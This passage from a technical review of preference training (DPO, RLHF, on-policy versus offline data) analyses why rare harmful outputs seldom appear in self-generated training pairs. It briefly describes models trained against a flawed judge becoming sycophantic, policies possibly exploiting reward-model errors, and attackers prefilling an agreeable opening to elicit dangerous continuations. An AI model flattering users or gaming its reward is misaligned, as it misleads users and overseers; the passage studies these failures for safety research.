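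A counterexample by Song and colleagues shows that the KL argument holds for RLHF but not for DPO. The insulting policy has infinite KL divergence, so it scores terribly on the RLHF objective, but DPO can still learn it.

The gradient argument concerns chosen responses that do appear in the dataset. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

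Zhang and colleagues let the reference probability of the chosen response shrink towards zero while holding the policy's own probability fixed. The response's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, then grows towards infinity, and the weight $\sigma(\cdot)$ falls to zero. But at the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so the two probabilities are equal and the weight is $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, whether the reference model gives the response half the time or once in $10^{40}$ samples.

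The bracketed part of the gradient does not vanish either. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's score is $1-p$. This is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1% and 0.1 for one at 90%, so unfamiliar text tends to produce larger updates.

The weight DPO gives a pair fades as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the reference policy, even though the response can still be very unlikely in absolute terms. For example, if $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the probability of a 50-token response from its reference value of $e^{-100}$ to $e^{-50}$, while leaving the rejected response unchanged, the gap in implicit reward is 5 and the weight drops to 0.7%. The model will still almost never produce the chosen response. Whether such a pair was worth including depends on what else the update changed, such as the probabilities of similar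 responses that the model does produce.

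## Why rare failures seldom enter self-generated pairs

A model can learn directly about a failure from a preference pair only if one of the two responses contains it. When the model writes both responses, the chance of this depends on how often it makes that particular mistake. A failure that occurs in one response out of ten will soon turn up among the rejected responses, but one that occurs in one out of a million probably won't.

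### How often sampling catches a failure

Suppose each response to a prompt has probability $p$ of being a failure, and a developer samples $n$ responses independently. All of them fail with probability $p^n$, and none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. In every other case the developer can pair a failure with an acceptable response, which happens with probability

$$q=1-(1-p)^n-p^n$$

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this formula for reasoning problems, where each answer is right or wrong, and notes that $q$ is close to $np$ when $p$ is small. With $p=0.05$, eight samples all get the same score about 66% of the time, according to *Where Groups Split* (2026). Both papers concern GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's score with its group's average, so the model learns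 nothing from a group with identical scores. A developer can still build a preference pair from eight harmless responses, but the pair will only contrast a better harmless response with a worse one.

The table below applies the formula to 10,000 prompts with eight samples each, assuming the failure is equally likely on every prompt. From here on, calculations without a named source are our own.

| Failure probability | Expected prompts with a contrasting pair | Expected failures in a billion uses |
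|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3,366 | 50 million |
| 1 in 100 | 773 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1,000 |

At the one-in-a-million failure rate in the last row, there is a 92% chance that none of the 80,000 sampled responses is a failure. The developer would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Yet the deployed model would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. This is why Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, treat even failures this rare as a large risk. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer gets about eight useful pairs among 10,000, if the judge recognizes the failures.

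### Why the push against a failure fades

Training also removes a failure more and more slowly as the failure becomes rarer. The simplest case is a model that works like a lookup table: each response $y$ has its own score $\theta_y$, unrelated to any other, and its probability is $\pi(y)=e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{z}e^{\theta_{z}}$. On-policy reinforcement learning samples a response $y'$ and changes the scores in the direction that makes $y'$ more likely, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average reward $R$. The derivative of $\log\pi(y')$ with respect to $\theta_y$ is $1-\pi(y)$ if $y'$ is the response $y$ itself, and $-\pi(y)$ otherwise. Averaging over all the responses the policy might sample gives

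$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-R\big)$$

The expected push against a failure is therefore proportional to its probability $p$. The push is strong each time the policy samples the failure, but this seldom happens. On-policy DPO has the same limitation. The normalizing sums cancel in the difference between two log-probabilities, leaving $\theta_{y_c}-\theta_{y_r}$, so a pair changes only the scores of its own two responses. Two samples contain one failure and one acceptable response with probability $2p(1-p)$.

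If there is just one acceptable response, whose reward is higher by $\Delta$, then after $t$ small reinforcement-learning steps of size $\eta$ a rare failure's probability is roughly

$$\frac{1}{p_t}\approx\frac{1}{p_0}+2\eta\Delta t$$

Halving a failure rate of 1 in 100 then takes 100 units of training, where a unit is $1/(2\eta\Delta)$ steps. Halving a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 units, and halving a rate of 1 in a million takes a million.

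Zhao and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in a real network rather than a lookup table. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They limited outputs to two tokens so that they could calculate exactly how likely the model was to produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. It kept falling under the researchers' own method, which trains a second model to find bad outputs for the first to unlearn. The slowdown may be less severe in ordinary training, because one prompt and two-token outputs gave the model little variety to generalize from.

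### The best policy still fails sometimes

Unlimited training would not remove the failure completely either. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For a harmful response $h$ and a good response $g$ whose reward is higher by $\Delta$, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(h)}{\pi^{*}(g)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g)}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

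The factor $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$ can be very small, but it is never zero for a finite reward gap. A gap of 1 makes the harmful response about 2.7 times rarer relative to the good one when $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times rarer when $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.1$, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall to about 1 in 220 million. So the best policy may be quite safe when $\beta$ is low, and the greater difficulty is reaching it through samples that hardly ever contain the failure.

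The judge assigns the gap in this formula, so if it wrongly prefers the harmful response, the exponent becomes positive and training makes the harm more common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who correct an AI judge with a limited number of expert labels before training against it. If the experts label the model's own responses, the labels tend to miss rare responses that the judge overrates. In a simplified case where $K$ distinct bad responses have a combined probability of $\epsilon$, this approach needs on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels, while the best possible sampling scheme needs about $K\log K$.

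The researchers also tested this on a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. They allowed only two answers to each of 58 questions, the correct one and the user's, and used a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing the model against this judge raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After they corrected the judge with 256 labels on the model's own answers, the error rate was still above 33%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took more than 14,000 draws from the model, but only 450 from a distribution designed to include the answers that the judge might overrate. These labels were on single answers, but preference pairs drawn from the model would also seldom include its rare answers.

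### What an average hides

Average reward is a poor measure of rare failures. In the two-token experiment, all the methods reached nearly the same average reward but assigned very different total probabilities to bad outputs. A failure with probability $p$ and a reward $\Delta$ below that of the usual response lowers the average by only $p\Delta$. One reward model's scores in one of Zhao and colleagues' larger experiments ran from about −7 to 7, so $\Delta$ could be at most about 14. At that gap, a one-in-a-million failure lowers the average by 0.000014, which a barely noticeable improvement in tone elsewhere could cancel out.

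The coverage theorems bound this kind of average. If one guaranteed an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible, the policy could still produce a failure with a gap of 14 once in 1,400 responses, or about 700,000 times in a billion uses. The average is also hard to measure precisely. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 5 billion responses to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.000014.

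A developer could penalize severely harmful outputs much more heavily, so that they count for more in the average. But the penalty still acts directly only when the model samples such an output, and Zhao and colleagues note that such changes usually reduce average-case performance.

### Rare responses and rare prompts

The calculations so far assume that the failure is equally likely on every prompt, but the same overall rate can also come from frequent failures on a few prompts. Suppose one model fails once in a million responses whatever the prompt, while another fails half the time on two prompts in every million and never on the rest. Both fail once in a million uses, but they need different training data.

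With 10,000 prompts and eight samples each, the first model produces both a failure and an acceptable response on an average of 0.08 prompts. Raising the number of samples to 8,000 per prompt increases that to about 80. The second model averages about 0.02 such prompts in either case, because there is a 2% chance that the 10,000 prompts include one that causes the failure. If they do, eight samples are almost certain to contain both kinds of response. More sampling therefore helps when the failure is a rare response to ordinary prompts, but a failure that only rare prompts cause requires a search for those prompts. If the model fails every time on such a prompt, more sampling will not produce an acceptable response, so one has to come from another source.

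An attacker can search for a prompt that makes the model fail, then repeat or share it, so a prompt that is rare in ordinary use may become common. The failure's frequency in ordinary conversations gives little indication of how often it will occur once the prompt is found.

Within a long response, the two cases overlap, because the text written so far acts as part of the prompt for the next token. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes on-policy reinforcement learning as a local improvement that changes the model's behaviour in the situations it reaches. If a model nearly always begins its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal, its samples contain little evidence about how it would continue after an agreeable opening. A user who can write the first words of the answer can make the model continue from such an opening.

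### When training on common failures reaches rare ones

The strongest objection to this argument is that a language model doesn't learn about each response separately. Its responses share features, so a model that learns to avoid common insults may also avoid insults it has never sampled. Song and colleagues give a small example in which this generalization works perfectly. The example has three responses, each with two numerical features, and a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The data compare only the first two.

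The three responses are polite, curt and insulting, with (politeness, rudeness) features of (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Weights of 10 for politeness and 1 for rudeness give them rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1. The policy starts by giving each response a third of the time. If it uses these features and correctly learns how much better the polite response is than the curt one, with $\beta=1$, it ends up with the following probabilities.

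| Response | In the data? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Yes | 33.3% | 98.9% |
| Curt | Yes | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| Insulting | No | 33.3% | 0.01% |

The probability of the insult falls nearly to zero even though no pair contains it, because the model learns from the polite and curt responses which direction is better. Song and colleagues print these same weights but conclude that the unseen response becomes more likely. That would be true only if the weights were swapped, making the unseen response the best of the three. Its probability would then rise to 98.9%, while both responses in the data would become less likely.

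Now suppose the unseen response is a polite answer that contains dangerous instructions. It matches the polite response in politeness and rudeness, but it also has a danger feature that neither the polite nor the curt response has. Comparing those two responses gives no information about danger, so training leaves that feature's weight unchanged. If the policy starts out giving polite and curt responses equally often and the dangerous one once in a million responses, training raises the polite response from 50% to 98.9%. The dangerous response rises with it, nearly doubling to about two in a million.

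This linear model can learn to avoid a harmful response that never appears in the pairs, provided some pair differs in the feature that makes the response harmful. If a more common dangerous answer had been the rejected response in some pairs, training could have lowered the weight on danger and suppressed the rare answer too. The sampling calculation then applies to a whole family of related failures, whose combined probability may be far higher than that of any one member. In the lookup table, the calculation applies to each response separately. A real network falls somewhere between these cases, and only tests on rare failures can show which ones it treats as related.

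### Good responses that are too rare to sample

Rare good responses are also unlikely to appear in a small sample. If a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, eight samples will almost certainly all be wrong. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the dead zone. On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35%, even with 16 attempts at each. Giving the model the opening of a reference solution, which it would rarely have written itself, made a substantial fraction of the unsolved training problems learnable.

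*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a strong correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems on which every sample fails and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. This doesn't show that the missing signal caused the poor performance, since a weaker model will fail on more problems anyway. A developer can easily spot trouble when all eight sampled answers are wrong, but may take eight harmless answers for success even if the model occasionally gives a harmful one.

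In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) recommend applying preference training to a large model before distilling it into a smaller one. Distillation trains the small model to imitate the larger one, but the small model tends to drop the larger one's rare behaviours. Preference training on the small model may then never sample a behaviour that developers want.

Their first test used points on a plane instead of text. The full distribution had eight clusters, of which the larger model could represent six and the distilled model three or four. The researchers chose one cluster as the target and rewarded samples near its centre. Before preference training, the larger model produced more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model. Across 20 runs per setting with PPO, GRPO and DPO, preference training before distillation reached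 higher rewards and concentrated better on the target in nearly all settings. When distillation came first, longer training did not close the gap. One version of DPO used a fixed dataset, but its pairs also came from the model's own starting distribution, so the experiment does not show whether outside examples would have helped.

The second test used SmolLM2 language models, with 360 million parameters before distillation and 135 million after. Preference training before distillation again gave better rewards and a closer match to the target, averaged over three runs with the one-word prompt "The". This is weaker evidence about rare behaviour because the two orders apply preference training to models of different sizes. In addition, the target was another model distilled from the larger one at a low sampling temperature, which favours the larger model's common outputs.

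Cha and Cho offer two explanations. The sampling trap is the scarcity calculated above. The learning trap is that the KL penalty grows without limit as the reference probability of a good response approaches zero, and that DPO's gradient vanishes. Like Zhang and colleagues' similar argument, the claim about DPO fails at the start of training because the policy and the reference model are then identical. The KL penalty is also less of a barrier than it sounds, so the main difficulty is finding a rare good response. With $\beta=0.1$, a good response that the reference policy gives once in a million times would make up half of the best policy's responses if its reward were about 1.4 higher than the usual response's.

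Once a rare good response is sampled, progress speeds up, because each increase in its probability makes it more likely to be sampled again. Progress against a rare failure slows down, because each decrease in its probability makes it less likely to be sampled again. In a lookup table with two responses and no KL penalty, the training needed to halve the probability of a one-in-a-million failure would be enough to raise an equally rare good response, with the same reward gap, to half of all answers.

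## Comparisons that change only the source of the responses

Since 2024, several groups have run experiments that keep the model and loss fixed and change only the source or age of the responses. Fresh on-policy responses usually give better results, for reasons that are only partly understood. Nearly all of these experiments measure the quality of typical answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about rare failures.

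### A large model in place of human judges

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) published the most detailed of the early comparisons, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on existing preference pairs and from then on treated its labels as the truth. They used it to relabel the pairs in four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's two sets of dialogues (one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness), and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.

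The policies had 770 million parameters. In the offline runs they learned directly from the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, those pairs served to train a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters. The policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt, and the proxy picked the better one. Both kinds of run used IPO, a close relative of DPO. If $g$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the losses for a single pair are

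$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta g),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\big(\beta g-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap $g$ grows. The IPO loss is lowest at $g=1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$, the usual setting in these experiments.

The design gave the offline runs some advantages. They learned from the golden model's labels, while the online policy learned from the labels of a smaller model trained to imitate it. Tang and colleagues also tried many learning rates, training lengths and values of $\beta$ offline but only one setting online. And they first fine-tuned the starting policy on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the offline pairs resembled the policy's own outputs. The comparison therefore mostly tests the effect of responses going out of date, rather than the effect of a different source's style.

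The golden model also supplied the win rates, on 2,048 prompts from the training data. The opponent was a policy trained online with the golden model as judge. The win rates reward any preference of the golden model that people don't share, so they can't show how large the gap would look to human readers. A sample of 2,048 responses also gives little information about rare failures.

### Win rate against distance from the start

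Tang and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting policy, so that they could compare runs at the same divergence even if the runs moved at different speeds. In both kinds of run, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the divergence grew. The fall is due to over-optimization, in which the policy still improves by the training signal while its answers get worse by the golden model's standard.

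At a given divergence, the online policies generally had the higher win rate. They also reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks. Their lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on harmlessness and the Chatbot Arena data.

The proxy's declining accuracy explains part of the fall in the online runs. Tang and colleagues took pairs from ten points along an online run and compared the proxy's preference labels with the golden model's. The labels agreed less as training went on, because the proxy had been trained on the original responses and the policy was now producing different ones. On-policy sampling updates the responses but not the proxy, which becomes outdated unless someone retrains it.

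### The same pairs in a different order

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the online lead, starting with coverage. A policy that changes during training produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains, and this variety might explain the lead. They saved every pair from an online run of 4,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step. Training a second policy on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, so that only the order differed.

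On three of the four tasks, policies trained on the shuffled pairs lost most of the online advantage and did little better than policies trained on the original dataset. On Chatbot Arena, they came much closer to the online result. Tang and colleagues detected no harm from light shuffling, and performance dropped only once the order was thoroughly mixed. So a policy can apparently learn from slightly stale responses, but it gains less from responses that appear thousands of steps too early or too late in training.

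### Pairs from a stronger policy

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse because the original responses were poor. They used the final policy of an online run to generate both responses to every prompt, and labelled the new pairs with the golden model. The new responses were much better than those in the original dataset, but a policy trained on them offline improved only slightly on its starting point, and its win rate stayed low even in runs of 20,000 steps.

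A formula for DPO suggests why. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, and derive the policy that minimizes the loss:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Only the ratio between the two distributions matters. In the earlier example of the tourist in Paris, a strong policy might always recommend either Notre-Dame or the Louvre, so its pairs would contrast one good answer with another. A weaker policy that recommends the countryside 89% of the time can learn from these pairs which sight to prefer, but the loss does not discourage the countryside answer because it appears in none of them.

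Tang and colleagues interpret the theory behind IPO as implying that the trained policy should improve on whichever policy generated the data. But the proof assumes that the generating policy gives every possible response some of the time, and a strong policy that has settled on a narrow range of answers effectively does not. The theoretical improvement is also in the win rate minus the KL penalty, so a trained policy that stays near its starting point could achieve it and still lose to the policy that generated the data.

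Later experiments by Pan and colleagues limit what can be concluded from this result. Performance rose consistently when they improved only the chosen responses, while varying only the rejected ones made little difference. Better chosen responses helped even when the quality gap within each pair stayed the same. Quality therefore matters, although raising it by taking both responses from a policy far from the one in training failed in the 2024 experiment.

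### Good classifiers and good writers

Offline training with DPO or IPO amounts to training the policy as a classifier that ranks two responses by their implicit rewards. The proxy preference model ranked about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size reached about 70% at best. If online training did better because the proxy ranks pairs more accurately, then offline policies that rank pairs more accurately should also generate better responses.

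Tang and colleagues found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate among the offline policies. The online policies wrote the best answers but classified the original pairs slightly less accurately than chance. An online policy never trains on a fixed set of pairs for long, because it begins to write different responses as soon as it learns to separate its current ones.

No policy, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance, so all of them were probably still far from the optimum. A policy at the optimum would rank these pairs almost perfectly, because its implicit reward would match the preferences it was trained on.

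The chosen responses in the original dataset became less likely in every run, as in the DPO run that Lambert describes, and the drop was largest in offline training. The lost probability went to responses outside the data. In online training, the model soon samples such responses, and the proxy can evaluate them.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that this loss of probability depends on the model and the data. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO made both responses in the pair less likely. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and pairs from models of different strengths, it made the chosen response more likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues think the larger model could separate the responses more easily because a GPT-4 answer and a GPT-3.5 answer differ more than two samples from one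 model do.

### Simpler losses and larger models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the loss explained the online lead, since IPO pushes the rejected response down as well as the chosen one up. They replaced it with plain fine-tuning on the better of two responses. The online policy still led on two of the three tasks they report, while on the third, Chatbot Arena, the offline policy did about as well or slightly better. But training on the shuffled pairs now gave almost the same results as the online run, so the order of the data mattered much less without a push against the rejected response.

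Finally, Tang and colleagues tested whether model size explained the gap. Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters still did better when trained online, though the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly with size. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed much faster on two of three tasks. Coverage therefore explains more of the difference in larger models than in the 770-million-parameter ones. Compute limits forced Tang and colleagues to use smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies, and three sizes are too few to show whether the remaining gap closes in the far larger models of 2026.

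### Data close to the starting policy

One change to the offline data that reliably helped was taking one response in each pair from the starting policy. Tang and colleagues compared a dataset that paired these responses with ones from an online policy after 800 steps to a dataset that paired responses from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps. Each dataset had responses from a weaker policy and a stronger one. Training on the first dataset gave better results, even though the responses in the second were better overall.

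A contrast between the two responses in a pair is therefore not enough if the policy would write neither of them. When at least one response comes from the starting policy, offline training can imitate the first stage of an online run, in which the policy corrects its current behavior. The original dataset, whose responses also resembled the starting policy's, was about as good as the mixed pairs, and which was better depended on the task.

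### When good answers are already likely

How much on-policy sampling helps also depends on where the good responses lie. Tajwar and colleagues studied this along with the negative gradient, meaning any update that lowers the probability of bad responses. Training methods often combine on-policy sampling with a negative gradient, but a method can use either one alone.

| | Raises good responses only | Also lowers bad responses |
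|---|---|---|
| **Fixed responses** | Fine-tuning on the chosen responses | DPO and IPO |
| **On-policy responses** | Fine-tuning on the best of several samples | PPO and on-policy DPO |

The simplest test used a toy problem in which each response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. The researchers made training less on-policy by drawing larger batches of samples, so that the policy had changed by the time it trained on the last of them. Fresher samples sped up learning considerably when the best strings were improbable under the starting policy, but helped much less when those strings were already probable.

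They then trained language models with rewards that depended only on length and were learned from preference pairs, as in ordinary RLHF. When the shortest responses were best, PPO learned faster from fresh samples. When responses near the average length of 203 were best, freshness hardly mattered, because the policy already wrote such responses. Fresh samples helped most in a harder version, where most responses in the labelled pairs were artificially short and unlike the policy's own. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions, fresher samples also led to higher scores from a large reward model used in place of human judges.

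The negative gradient helped under the same conditions. Offline DPO outperformed fine-tuning on the chosen responses when short responses were best, but the two performed equally well when responses of average length were best. On the toy problem, adding a term that penalized bad strings to the fine-tuning loss removed most of the difference between fine-tuning and IPO.

The benefits of on-policy sampling and a negative gradient added up. On-policy DPO, which uses both, did better than offline DPO and PPO when the best responses were far from the starting policy. On-policy sampling supplies examples of what the policy now does, and the negative gradient lets the policy learn more from each batch. PPO also pushes against bad responses to some extent, so the ranking may partly reflect details of the algorithms. Tajwar and colleagues don't claim that on-policy DPO will always beat PPO.

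Length is unusually convenient for this kind of experiment because every batch contains some responses that are a little shorter than others. A policy can therefore move in steps towards responses it would almost never have written at the start. A rare harmful answer may have no milder versions among the policy's ordinary samples, in which case this gradual movement isn't possible.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

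Tajwar and colleagues use the two directions of the KL divergence to connect on-policy sampling and the negative gradient. Let $q$ be the best policy and $p$ the policy being trained. The forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the best policy's responses, so it is large if $p$ gives very little probability to any good answer. Reducing it is mode-covering. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over the responses of $p$ itself, so it is large if $p$ often gives bad answers. Reducing it is mode-seeking, because $p$ can keep it low by giving only one kind of good answer.

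Offline fine-tuning on good responses minimizes the forward divergence. RLHF minimizes the reverse one, as its objective shows. In a lookup table, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the score of response $y$ by

$$\text{forward: }\eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big),\qquad\text{reverse: }\eta\,p(y)\left(\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

Suppose Notre-Dame and the Louvre are equally good answers to the tourist, but the policy nearly always recommends the countryside. The table shows the result of five steps with $\eta=1$.

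| | Notre-Dame | Louvre | Countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.0% | 1.0% | 89.0% |
| Best policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| After five mode-covering steps | 53.8% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| After five mode-seeking steps | 91.4% | 1.5% | 7.1% |

Mode-seeking training removes the bad answer faster, but it does so by recommending Notre-Dame almost every time. This is because the factor $p(y)$ in the reverse update makes the first push towards Notre-Dame about seven times as strong as the push towards the Louvre, though both fall far short of their targets. Given enough steps, both methods would reach the best policy, but developers usually stop well before that, so a good answer that was rare at the start stays rare.

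The same factor slows mode-seeking training against rare failures, so the training is fast in this example only because the bad answer is the most common one.

The argument is less complete for DPO. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for suitable pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response separates it from the chosen one at least as fast as only raising the probability of the chosen response. They don't prove this for every dataset, and the result doesn't cover responses outside the pairs.

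### How far the coverage theorems fit these results

The theorems about DPO and RLHF make coverage central, yet Tang and colleagues conclude that coverage alone does not explain why online methods outperform offline ones. The conflict arises partly because "coverage" has two meanings. In the shuffling experiment, it means the set of responses in the pooled data, while in the theorems it measures how much less often the data source gives a response than another policy does.

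But the shuffled pairs have good coverage in both senses. Each successive policy in the online run generated one of the pool's 4,000 batches, so any response is at least 1/4,000 as likely in the pool as under any one of those policies. This bound is far tighter than a fixed dataset usually provides, but training on the shuffled pairs still did not reproduce the online result.

A second and more important difference is that the proofs assume the learner finds the policy with the lowest loss on its data. Shuffling the data doesn't change which policy that is. In the earlier example with three rounds of 3,000 pairs, a learner that fitted all 9,000 pairs at once should end up at least roughly as close to the best policy as one that took them round by round. But real training takes a limited number of small steps, so the order of the pairs can decide where it ends. The shuffling experiment exposes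 this effect, which the theorems leave out. It doesn't refute the theorems, which show that poor coverage can ruin offline training but don't guarantee that gradient descent succeeds when coverage is good.

Several of the 2024 results fit a role for coverage. Pairs from a strong but distant policy failed, as expected if they contain none of the responses that the trained policy needs to unlearn. The shuffled pairs also came close to the online result with a simpler loss, on Chatbot Arena and in larger models. It remains unclear why the order matters so much when a small model trains with a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses. Tang and colleagues conjecture that a policy can't use the contrast between two responses when both are too far from what it would write, but none of their experiments isolates this.

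Pan and colleagues state a stronger coverage result, that gradient descent on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response that is missing from the data. This cannot be true in general. Even in a lookup table, where training changes only the scores of the paired responses, the probabilities must sum to one, so the missing response's probability usually rises or falls a little. In a network with shared features it can change a lot, as Song and colleagues' experiment with unseen responses showed.

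### How fresh the samples need to be

Later work on larger models has confirmed that samples can be somewhat stale. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that generated the responses to the latest weights. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses, so even there the model learned from its own responses.

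They trained separate models for mathematics and general chat. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate according to two judges.

| Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
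| 100 | 58.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| 5 | not tested | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |

Refreshing the samples once every 100 updates worked as well in mathematics as refreshing them at every step, within the margin of error. Tajwar and colleagues had found that PPO learned more slowly from samples only a few updates old. The two findings are compatible if staleness depends on how far the policy moves between refreshes rather than on the number of updates. Tajwar and colleagues also measured the speed of learning, whereas the mathematics comparison used the quality of the best checkpoint.

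In the mathematics runs, a program compared each final answer with the known solution, so no model's judgment affected the training labels or the scores. The benefit of refreshing is therefore not just an artifact of simulated judges. It was much smaller than in chat, though, at about 5 percentage points compared with 22 to 30.

The size of the chat result depends heavily on the judge. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, online training beat offline training by 23 points with GPT-4 as the judge but only 12 with GPT-4o. Such scores don't carry over well between evaluations. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, compares offline, online and combined DPO. It uses different judges for these tuning runs and for the final evaluation, and treats scores as comparable only within the same table.

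Kim and colleagues later tested refreshing in a more tightly controlled summarization experiment, in which the offline run reused the on-policy run's first pairs. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, labelled the pairs with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, and used GPT-5 mini to judge the results. The on-policy run did better on average over five repetitions, and that advantage can only come from its later samples and their labels.

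Their chat experiments show that the lead of on-policy training does not depend on the DPO loss. They tried preference distillation, in which the policy learns from the reward model's estimated probability that one response beats the other, instead of just which response won. With preference distillation, the policy's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 36.5% offline and 44.0% after three on-policy rounds, a bigger difference than with DPO.

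The on-policy model's lead mostly disappeared outside chat. After three rounds or passes of DPO, both policies scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The on-policy model was slightly ahead on grade-school mathematics (77.3% against 76.5%) and slightly behind on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (55.5% against 57.2%).

### Where fresh samples did not help

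Most of these comparisons vary the age of the responses, but *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) also varies which model wrote them. The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs that a reward model had picked from 64 responses to each prompt. EuroLLM-9B wrote the responses in one version and the smaller aya-3B wrote them in the other, with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

When Zhang, Basirat and Elliott trained EuroLLM on all seven languages together, its average gain on their benchmark was 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's, and aya-3B's responses did better in Danish. They report that the model's own responses worked clearly better and attribute this to who wrote the responses rather than to their quality, but these results support those conclusions less strongly. The aya-3B model was also weaker, with a starting score of 48.4 on the Danish tasks against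 EuroLLM's 65.0, so an outside model of equal strength would have made a cleaner test.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott found no benefit from refreshing the samples in their one trial. On the Danish tasks, training on a fixed set of EuroLLM's own responses raised the score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. They suggest that the online policy exploited errors in the reward model, but they did not test this. The online run also chose from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, and they call the result only suggestive. Many of the tasks measure knowledge and comprehension, where Kim and colleagues also saw little difference.

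Training on fresh responses usually works better than training on fixed pairs, but a labeller too weak to judge the fresh responses can reverse that result. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* (2026) used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to label pairs for a policy six times its size. With the paper's own variant of DPO, the policy did consistently better when trained on fixed pairs than on its own fresh responses. The fixed pairs resembled the labeller's training data, whereas the policy's responses differed from it. Tang and colleagues' proxy also lost accuracy on responses unlike its training data, but slowly enough for the online runs to stay ahead.

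## Mixing the model's own responses with outside ones

Developers can combine the model's own responses with outside ones, in a single dataset or one after the other. Since 2025, several studies have tested how much of each to use and in what order. Published training reports provide some evidence of what developers do in practice.

### A half-and-half mixture
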